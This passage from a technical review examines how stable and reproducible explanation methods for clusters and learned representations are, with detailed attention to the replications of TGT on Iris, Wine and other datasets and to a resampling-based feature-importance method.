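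They conclude that accuracy and stability are not associated, although one sentence in the appendix says the opposite, apparently by mistake. The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that an analyst can't use accuracy as a substitute for measuring stability. Each line across datasets had at most 13 points, and the correction for multiple tests made a moderate relationship hard to detect. In regression, all of these lines sloped upward, but they aren't independent evidence because the methods shared the same datasets.

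For clusters, accuracy and stability tended to rise together, with some exceptions. On measurements of bees from nine species, single linkage found nearly the same groups every time (stability 0.993), but those groups matched the true species poorly (agreement 0.472).

### Retraining on the same data

Gan and colleagues changed the sample and retrained at the same time, so their scores combine the two sources of variation. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies the effect of retraining alone. It compares attributions for neural networks that plan vehicle routes, using four training runs per model that differ only in the random seed. The same location ranked first in about half of the comparisons between runs. The same family of related features ranked first in 63% to 99% of them, depending on the model.

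Broad summaries, such as those by gene family, tend to be more stable than detailed rankings, partly because two runs are more likely to agree by chance when there are only a few families to choose from. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly found that correlations between different models' attributions stayed stable across training seeds, although individual attribution maps can vary. If only the gene family is consistent across runs, the result is little help to an analyst who needs to know which gene to study.

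### Building resampling into the explanation

Quetti, Ballante and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable cluster analysis*, use resampling to produce an explanation rather than to test an existing one. Their method is a form of bagging, which combines results from many runs on different samples. It scores each feature's importance, which *Cluster LOCO* (2026) describes as how much the feature contributed to clusters that an algorithm has already found. This differs from selecting features to cluster on.

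The method works as follows:

1. Put the features on a common scale.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and choose a random subset of the features.
3. Run k-means on them, then assign every point in the original dataset to the nearest centre.
4. Calculate the mutual information between each chosen feature and the clusters, and rescale the results so that the highest is 1.
5. Repeat 100 times and average each feature's scores over the runs that used it.

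Mutual information measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about a feature. Suppose cells fall into two clusters, and half of all cells have a gene switched on. If the gene is on in every cell of one cluster and off in every cell of the other, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is on in half the cells in each cluster, the mutual information is 0.

The average gives more weight to runs with well-separated clusters. If I is a feature's rescaled mutual information in a run and w is the run's weight, then:

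importance = (sum of w × I) / (sum of w)

Each run's weight is its Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between points in different clusters by the largest distance between points in the same cluster. For example, if a feature scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 in three runs with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, its importance is 0.59/0.7 ≈ 0.84. The plain average would be 0.70.

Mutual information doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, so the scores can be computed without matching clusters between runs. Quetti and colleagues also choose a consensus grouping, the run whose clusters are closest on average to those of all the other runs. They measure closeness by the variation of information, which doesn't depend on the numbering either.

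The first test of the method used 297 points in three clusters. Two features had three peaks, one had two, and three were noise. The table shows the importance scores from runs that each used five of the six features. This version of the Bayesian bootstrap also draws some points from a prior distribution.

| Feature | No resampling | Ordinary bootstrap | Bayesian bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂, three peaks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
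| X₃, three peaks | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| X₁, two peaks | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Noise features | 0.13 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.12–0.13 |

The method clearly separated the informative features from the noise, but resampling made almost no difference to the scores. It also ranked the features sensibly even though the consensus groupings were poor, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.50–0.59 against the true clusters. Resampling helped the groupings more when each run used three features, raising the index from 0.76 to 0.94 with the ordinary bootstrap and to 1.00 with the Bayesian bootstrap.

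X₂ and X₃ both separate the three true clusters almost perfectly, so they have nearly the same mutual information with those clusters. Quetti and colleagues count it as a success that X₂ ranked above X₃ and criticise older methods for scoring the two about equally, but equal scores seem at least as reasonable.

In three further simulations, with overlapping, unequal or internally correlated clusters, the method again gave all the noise features low scores. However, it would not distinguish a cause from its copy, because it scores each feature separately. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₄ would both score highly. This makes the scores more stable than TGT's choice of a single feature, but the explanation includes more features.

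On the wine dataset, flavonoids ranked first and proline third. Standardising the features prevented proline from dominating as it probably did in the unscaled PCA described earlier. The consensus grouping scored 0.91, barely better than the 0.90 for ordinary k-means.

The results on breast cancer data are harder to accept. The method ranked mitoses (cell divisions) fourth of nine features, with a score of about 0.78, while three older methods based on decision trees ranked this feature last. This may be because the method estimates the features' distributions as if they were continuous, although the features are whole-number ratings. The score varied by only about 0.01 between repetitions, but that doesn't show which ranking is right.

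These small variations also don't show how much the scores would change with new patients, because each repetition averaged 100 runs on the same dataset, which removes most of the random variation. The average can also hide disagreement between runs. A feature that scores 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the others gets the same 0.5 as one that always scores 0.5. Reporting the spread across individual bootstrap runs would show the difference. The experiments also assumed that the correct number of clusters was known, which is rarely true in practice.

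### Stable but wrong

Clusters can be stable even when there are no real groups. In the earlier example, k-means splits a single population of cells by the activity of one gene. If it were run separately on two independent samples of 100 cells, the two cuts would typically put about 7% or 8% of cells on different sides, for an adjusted Rand index of roughly 0.7. With 10,000 cells in each sample, fewer than 1% would change sides and the index would rise to about 0.97. The explanation "raise the gene by 1.6" would hardly change either.

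Resampling would reveal the false clusters if the cells had two unrelated genes with equal variance. Every line through the mean would then be an equally good cut, so the direction of the k-means cut would change from sample to sample. If one gene varied much more than the other, k-means would split the cells by that gene every time, and the false clusters would be stable again.

Von Luxburg reviews a general proof that if k-means always found the best solution, and only one solution were best, its clusters would become perfectly stable as the dataset grew, even with the wrong number of clusters. Real k-means can stop at different solutions depending on its starting centres, which makes some errors in the number of clusters easier to detect. For example, if the data contain two well-separated clusters and the analyst asks for three, the algorithm splits one cluster about half of the time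 and the other cluster otherwise. Asking for too few clusters can give either stable or unstable results.

A tester can guard against false clusters by measuring stability on simulated data without groups. If cells from a single simulated population also score 0.97, a score of 0.97 on the real data is not evidence of two cell types.

Even real, stable clusters may not mean what an analyst thinks they do. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) divides learners into five clusters that reappear almost perfectly in bootstrap samples. It reports that the clusters reflect how engaged the learners are, so a teacher who used them to judge mastery could be misled.

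Resampling also can't reveal a fault that affects the whole dataset. In the earlier example, technicians used a more sensitive machine for half of the cells. If there are 1,000 cells, a random subsample of 700 will almost always contain between 330 and 370 from each machine, so the same clusters and explanation will keep appearing. If the tester knows which machine measured each cell, clustering each machine's cells separately would expose the fault. If one faulty machine measured every cell, only new measurements could expose it.

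## Independent replications and what a failure to match implies

Two teams published replications of TGT in 2021, and both replications probably began as coursework at the University of Amsterdam. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker et al., 2021) describes a one-month master's course there in which groups of three or four students repeat the experiments of a recent paper and, if the original code is public, extend the method. Both teams named their code repositories after the course. Reijnaers and colleagues also listed the university as their affiliation and submitted their report in January 2021, when the course took place. Lucic and colleagues quote a reviewer who praised one report's understanding of "coverage, correctness, and counterfactual explanations", which fits TGT closely.

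If both teams took the same course, their replications are less independent than they look, though neither team included any of the original researchers. Several groups in the course worked on the same paper with the same teaching assistant. Thirty groups submitted reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which accepted nine, so other students may have tried TGT and never published their results. Reviewers rejected reports mainly for repeating only a fraction of the original work or offering no new insights.

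### From the supplied encoder to new code

Reijnaers and colleagues started with the original code and trained encoders from Plumb and colleagues. They updated the code to run on newer software and got identical results on every dataset. This makes it unlikely that the published numbers came from a copying error or depended on an old software version. The reproduction can't show whether the supplied encoders were unusually favourable, because it used the same ones.

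They then retrained every encoder and learned every explanation again with the same code. The results were very similar, except that coverage on Iris was 0.66 instead of 0.833. This gap carried over to the modified version of Iris, which they call corrupted. They attribute the gap to having marked the groups by hand on a slightly different plot.

Finally, they spent about two weeks rewriting everything, including the autoencoder. This version used k-means to form the groups. Its results were similar to or better than the originals, and coverage on Iris rose to 0.94.

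| Version | Encoder | Groups | Code | Coverage on Iris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | By hand | Original | 0.833 |
| Reproduction | Original | By hand | Original, updated | 0.833 |
| Retrained | New | By hand, on a new plot | Original, updated | 0.66 |
| Rewritten | New | K-means | New | 0.94 |

The retrained version had the lowest coverage, although the rewritten version changed more. This is some evidence against the idea that TGT works only with its inventors' code. But the rewritten version's coverage of 0.94 doesn't explain why the retrained version reached only 0.66, because the rewritten version also changed the grouping and the scale of the representation. K-means tends to form compact groups, which are easier for a translation to match than groups with irregular outlines.

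The single-cell results were harder to replicate. Reijnaers and colleagues could match them only by using the original team's model configuration file, and they left this dataset out of the rewritten version because they lacked the computing power. The independent evidence therefore covers datasets with 4 to 14 features, but not data with thousands of genes, where an analyst would most need help.

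### Other representations and datasets

Reijnaers and colleagues also tried the rewritten code with six other dimensionality reduction methods. Three are linear: PCA, sparse PCA, which uses fewer features in each component, and truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the average first. The other three are nonlinear. Kernel PCA applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation, Isomap is designed to preserve distances along the curved surface on which the data lie, and locally linear embedding (LLE) is designed to preserve each point's position relative to its neighbours.

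They also added three datasets: measurements of wheat seeds, chemical measurements of wine, and the composition of glass. The table gives correctness, then coverage, for the longest explanations tried. The last row is explained below.

| Representation | Housing, 6 groups | Iris, 3 groups | Heart, 8 groups | Seeds, 3 groups | Wine, 3 groups | Glass, 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.33 |
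| PCA | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Truncated SVD | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Sparse PCA | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.99, 0.99 | – | – | – |
| Isomap | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.61 |
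| LLE | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.33, 0.45 |
| *Score if every pair of different groups fails* | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The low scores are probably worse than they look, because the averages seem to include each group paired with itself. A group matches itself almost perfectly without any shift. With g groups, these self-pairs make up 1/g of all pairs, so the average would be about 1/g even if TGT failed completely. No score in the table is below 1/g, although for Isomap on Wine the report shows a pair of groups with zero correctness and coverage in both directions.

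If self-pairs score 1, the average for pairs of different groups is:

(g × reported score − 1) / (g − 1)

This gives (3 × 0.39 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.09 for the autoencoder on Wine and (6 × 0.22 − 1)/5 ≈ 0.06 for Isomap on Housing, so TGT explained almost nothing in either case. High scores hardly change; for example, 0.97 on Housing becomes 0.96.

Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that Isomap and LLE are poorly suited to TGT because they can bend or twist the data in ways that a translation can't capture. The Housing and Heart Disease results support this, but both methods did well on Seeds, where the autoencoder did badly. The failures therefore depend on the combination of data and representation.

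Curvature can't explain the results on Wine, where even PCA scored only 0.40. PCA is a linear mapping, so translating one group by the difference between the group means always aligns the two means. A good translation should therefore exist for at least some of the pairs, but TGT failed to find it.

The units of measurement are a more likely cause. As described earlier, the wine data were probably unscaled, so the representation depended almost entirely on proline. After rescaling, one unit of proline would have moved a wine by only about a = 0.01 in the representation. The L1 penalty shortens a shift by λ/(2a²), and the smallest non-zero λ tried was 0.5:

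0.5 / (2 × 0.01²) = 2,500

This is more than the difference in proline between any two wines in the dataset, so the penalty would have removed the shift completely. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, but an ordinary gradient step of size 1 would close only 0.02% of the remaining gap, so covering 95% of the distance would take about 15,000 steps. Putting the features on a common scale first would probably have helped much more than using a more flexible form of explanation.

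The scores on Wine also stayed the same however many features the explanation used. Reijnaers and colleagues concluded that one feature is enough to explain the differences between the groups. But the scores would also stay the same if the explanation hardly moved the groups.

### How a tight representation inflates the scores

Reijnaers and colleagues found that correctness and coverage can be misleadingly high when the representation's variance is low, especially below the threshold ε.

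Suppose the representation is a single number and ε is 1. One group lies between −0.15 and 0.15, and another between 0.45 and 0.75. The two most distant points are 0.9 apart, and 0.9² = 0.81 is less than ε, so every point in one group is near every point in the other. Both scores are 1 without any shift. If an encoder multiplied all the positions by 10, the closest points in the two groups would be 3 apart and both scores would be 0, although the plot would look the same apart from the numbers on its axis.

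Reijnaers and colleagues kept the outliers when they rescaled each representation to a variance of 10, because an outlier may belong to a group that really is different. But a few outliers can account for most of the variance. For example, 99 points at 0 and one at 32 have a variance of about 10.

The rescaling also failed for truncated SVD on the Glass data, so they multiplied that representation by a further 20. The published plot suggests that the program may have pooled the two coordinates when it calculated the variance. After the correction, the first coordinate runs from about 122 to 130, so it must have run from about 6.1 to 6.5 before. It is far from zero because truncated SVD doesn't subtract the average. If the coordinates were pooled, the difference between a first coordinate near 6.3 and a second near 0 would contribute (6.3/2)² ≈ 9.9 to the variance, bringing it close to 10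 with hardly any spread among the points.

Truncated SVD shows a similar offset on Housing and Heart Disease, where nobody corrected it by hand, so its perfect scores there may be partly inflated. PCA also scored 0.99 or 1.00 on these datasets without the same problem, so the main result for linear methods probably holds.

Reijnaers and colleagues suggest setting ε from the variance of each representation and handling outliers separately. They call the original paper's lack of detail about ε a minor limitation, but it seems more serious than that because the scores depend so heavily on ε.

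### The replication by Verma and colleagues

Verma and colleagues mostly matched the original results. They chose their groups by hand, as Plumb and colleagues had done, so their replication doesn't test whether TGT also works with groups chosen by an algorithm. Two teams that mark obvious clumps on similar plots will usually choose similar groups, which may explain part of the agreement.

They also extended TGT with scaling, which improved the results on modified synthetic data. Reijnaers and colleagues proposed the same kind of extension without testing it. Each feature would have a multiplier m as well as a shift δ:

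x′ = m × x + δ

This could express an explanation such as "double the income" and match groups of unequal spread.

Scaling doesn't have to make the explanations for different pairs inconsistent. If group 0 becomes group 1 through m₁ and δ₁, and group 2 through m₂ and δ₂, then undoing the first change and applying the second gives the explanation from group 1 to group 2:

x′ = (m₂/m₁) × x + δ₂ − (m₂/m₁) × δ₁

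This works as long as m₁ isn't zero. With m₁ = 2, δ₁ = 1, m₂ = 6 and δ₂ = 5, the result is x′ = 3x + 2. A value of 4 in group 0 becomes 9 in group 1 and 29 in group 2, and 3 × 9 + 2 is also 29.

The explanations become harder to read, however. Suppose incomes in one group run from 99 to 101 and in another from 97 to 103. The averages are equal, but matching the groups means tripling every income and subtracting 200. It is much clearer to say that the second group has the same average but a wider spread. An improvement on synthetic data also doesn't show how often real groups differ in this way. If the planted difference was a change of scale, the test favoured the extension just as the original modified-data test favoured translations.

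### How large the Iris gap is

The fall in coverage on Iris from 0.833 to 0.66 could come from a single pair of groups. Three groups give six ordered pairs. If five pairs had perfect coverage and the sixth had none, the average would be 5/6 ≈ 0.833. If one more pair fell from perfect coverage to none, the average would be 4/6 ≈ 0.67, which is close to 0.66.

This is only an illustration, because neither paper gives numbers for each pair. The original paper's heatmap of the Iris pairs shows the scores only as shades. Many other combinations would give the same averages, such as a moderate fall in all six pairs.

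The arithmetic also changes if the averages include self-pairs, as they seem to in the rewritten version. With nine pairs, one complete failure would lower the average by only 0.11, so the gap would equal about one and a half failed pairs. Coverage between different groups would have fallen from about 0.75 to 0.49, and the original result would mean that one target flower in four, rather than one in six, had no shifted flower near it.

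Either way, it is easy to misjudge the gap from the average alone. A user who compared only the unaffected groups might notice no difference, while a user interested in the failed pair would have no usable explanation.

### Separating the possible causes

Retraining changed several things at once, and each possible cause of a mismatch would leave different evidence. The new encoder arranged the flowers differently, Reijnaers and colleagues marked new groups on the new plot, and TGT searched for new explanations. The threshold stayed at 0.75, although the new encoder may have spread the data more widely.

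| Possible cause | Sign it would leave |
|---|---|
| Grouping | Coverage recovers when the new encoder is used with the original groups |
| Representation | Coverage stays low on the new encoder with either set of groups |
| Randomness in the search for explanations | Coverage varies when the tester repeats the search with the same encoder and groups |
| Threshold | Coverage recovers when the tester resets ε to give the same self-similarity as before |
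| Code or software | Coverage also changes with the supplied encoder and original groups |
| An original result that was wrong or unusually good | Most retrained encoders score well below 0.833 |

The identical results with the supplied encoders largely rule out the software update as the cause. Randomness in the search is also a less likely cause than it would be for a single run, because Reijnaers and colleagues kept the best of 55 searches. The other causes remain possible.

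The threshold could have a large effect on the score. If the new encoder made every distance 20% longer, squared distances would grow by 44%. The squared distance between a pair of flowers would then rise from 0.6 to 0.86, and the pair would no longer count as near, so an equally good explanation could get a lower score.

Reijnaers and colleagues blame the grouping, which is plausible. Iris contains 50 flowers from each of three species, and two overlap. A person can draw the boundary between those two in different places, and moving it can make one group wider than the other. A translation would then cover the wider group poorly. In that case, correctness should also have fallen for the translation in the opposite direction, but they mention only coverage.

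A crossed rerun would test their explanation. The tester combines each encoder with each grouping, learns new explanations for every combination and measures coverage. To transfer a grouping, the tester keeps the list of flowers in each group and ignores the outlines on the old plot. Two of the four results are already known:

| | Original groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.83 | a |
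| New encoder | b | 0.66 |

If a is 0.66 and b is 0.83, coverage depends on the grouping, which caused the gap. If a is 0.83 and b is 0.66, coverage depends on the encoder. If both are low, each grouping may work only on the plot used to draw it. This is plausible because flowers that clump together in one representation may be scattered in another.

For results in between, the tester can divide the gap by averaging over the order in which the two changes occur:

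effect of grouping = ((0.83 − a) + (b − 0.66)) / 2

effect of encoder = ((0.83 − b) + (a − 0.66)) / 2

These are Shapley values calculated for the two changes instead of for features, and they always add up to the gap of 0.17. For example, if a = 0.70 and b = 0.80, the grouping accounts for 0.135 of the gap and the encoder for 0.035.

The tester should repeat the comparison with ε adjusted to each representation to separate out the threshold's effect. Reporting all six pairs would also show whether one pair caused the gap. This takes little computing time. On a laptop processor, the rewritten code trained the Iris encoder in about 0.1 hours and ran all the searches for explanations in about 0.8 hours.

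### What a mismatch doesn't show without the spread between runs

A crossed rerun explains why these two runs differ, but it doesn't show whether a coverage of 0.66 is unusual, because there is only one original encoder and one retrained encoder. Training ten or twenty encoders would show how much coverage normally varies. At the speeds above, training ten would take about nine hours.

Suppose coverage varies between retrained encoders with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.14, so a gap of 0.17 is unremarkable. If the standard deviation between encoders is only 0.02, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.028. The gap is about six times that, so something must have changed systematically. The published results are compatible with either case.

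Keeping only the best of 55 searches hides how much the scores vary between searches. All 55 also use the same trained encoder, so they don't show how much scores would vary if the encoder were retrained. A user who runs TGT once may therefore get a lower score than either paper reports.

Selection can also make an honest replication look like a failure. If a team trains ten encoders and publishes the best result, a new encoder trained the same way has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring lower. There is no evidence that Plumb and colleagues selected their Iris encoder like this, but one published figure isn't enough to rule it out.

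A mismatch may also come from the people doing the replication. Breznau and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams repeat the calculations of one study and found that results varied between teams, although one would expect very little variation in such a task. Replicating TGT leaves more room for choice, because people mark the groups by hand. A reviewer quoted by Lucic and colleagues criticised another student report for not establishing whether its set-up or its code caused its failure to reproduce the original results. The same objection applies, more mildly, to the Iris gap.

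### Two readings of a changed explanation

Plumb and colleagues argue that when the representation changes, the explanation should change too. If a new encoder relies on petal length where the old one relied on petal width, an explanation still based on petal width would be wrong about the new encoder. By this argument, a different explanation after retraining can be a sign that TGT is working.

This is a good reason to accept a change in an explanation's content, but not a fall in coverage. If TGT had adapted successfully to the new encoder, it could have selected different features and still scored 0.83. The lower score means that, at this threshold, the translations fitted the new groups less well.

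The other reading is based on what the user wants to know. A botanist who asks how two kinds of iris differ usually isn't interested in the encoder. If one training run gives "longer petals" and the next gives "narrower sepals", each answer may describe its own encoder correctly, but the botanist no longer has one answer about the flowers, even if the change can be explained.

Plumb and colleagues can't rely on the first reading alone, because they also concluded that TGT's explanations match real patterns in the data. To support that conclusion, they need either explanations that recur across reasonable encoders or independent evidence that one encoder is better than another. Their retraining test gives some support, because the explanations between the old groups stayed generally similar, although they became noisier.

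The Iris gap doesn't show whether the botanist's answer would change, because Reijnaers and colleagues report the fall in coverage but not which features the explanations used before and after retraining. The same explanation can score lower when the representation is more widely spread, and two different explanations can have the same coverage.

A more direct test would train many encoders, match their groups by the flowers they contain, and compare the shifts. If petal length rose in 19 of 20 explanations for the same pair of groups, the botanist could reasonably treat it as a pattern in the data, although all the encoders might share a bias. If the explanations alternated between petal length and petal width, the botanist should report a tie.

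### How a comparative claim can survive a mismatch

A replication can fail to match some numbers and still support the original claim. CartoonX explains an image classifier's decision by keeping only the smooth regions of the image that matter to that decision. Its inventors claimed that its explanations are easier to interpret, that it works with any classifier, and that it distorts the model's output less than other methods while keeping fewer numerical components of the image.

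*[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX* tested these claims separately. The replicators used the original code for the first claim, wrote new code for the second because none was public, and switched to a vision transformer for the third. Some distortion results didn't match exactly, but the claim of lower distortion still held. They also found that some settings were unclear in both the paper and the code, so small differences in the numbers were to be expected.

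The distortion claim could hold even if the replicated numbers differed from the originals, because it compares methods. If the original distortions were 0.10 for CartoonX and 0.20 for a rival, and a replication found 0.13 and 0.22, neither number would match, but CartoonX would still have the lower distortion. The evidence that CartoonX's explanations are easier to interpret is weaker, since it rests on the replicators' own judgement of the pictures.

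The tester could make the Iris result more informative with a similar comparison, applying TGT and the difference between group means to the same retrained encoder and groups. If both had a coverage of about 0.66, the groups would probably be hard for any translation to match. If the difference between means still reached 0.83, TGT would have missed a better translation.

Some mismatches are too broad for this defence. *Reproducibility study of "LICO"* examined a method that uses text descriptions to improve an image classifier and its explanations, and could not reproduce most of the published results. The TGT replications are much closer to the CartoonX case, since their results mostly matched, with one clear discrepancy.

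Successfully running the original code also doesn't guarantee that a method will work elsewhere. Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, studied a way of applying feature attributions to models trained without labels, such as autoencoders. They needed only minor fixes to run the original code, but their additional experiments cast doubt on the robustness of two central claims: that the scores identify the important features of an input, and that they identify the training examples that best explain a new one. Similarly, TGT gave identical results with the supplied encoders, and its worst failures appeared only with new datasets and representations.
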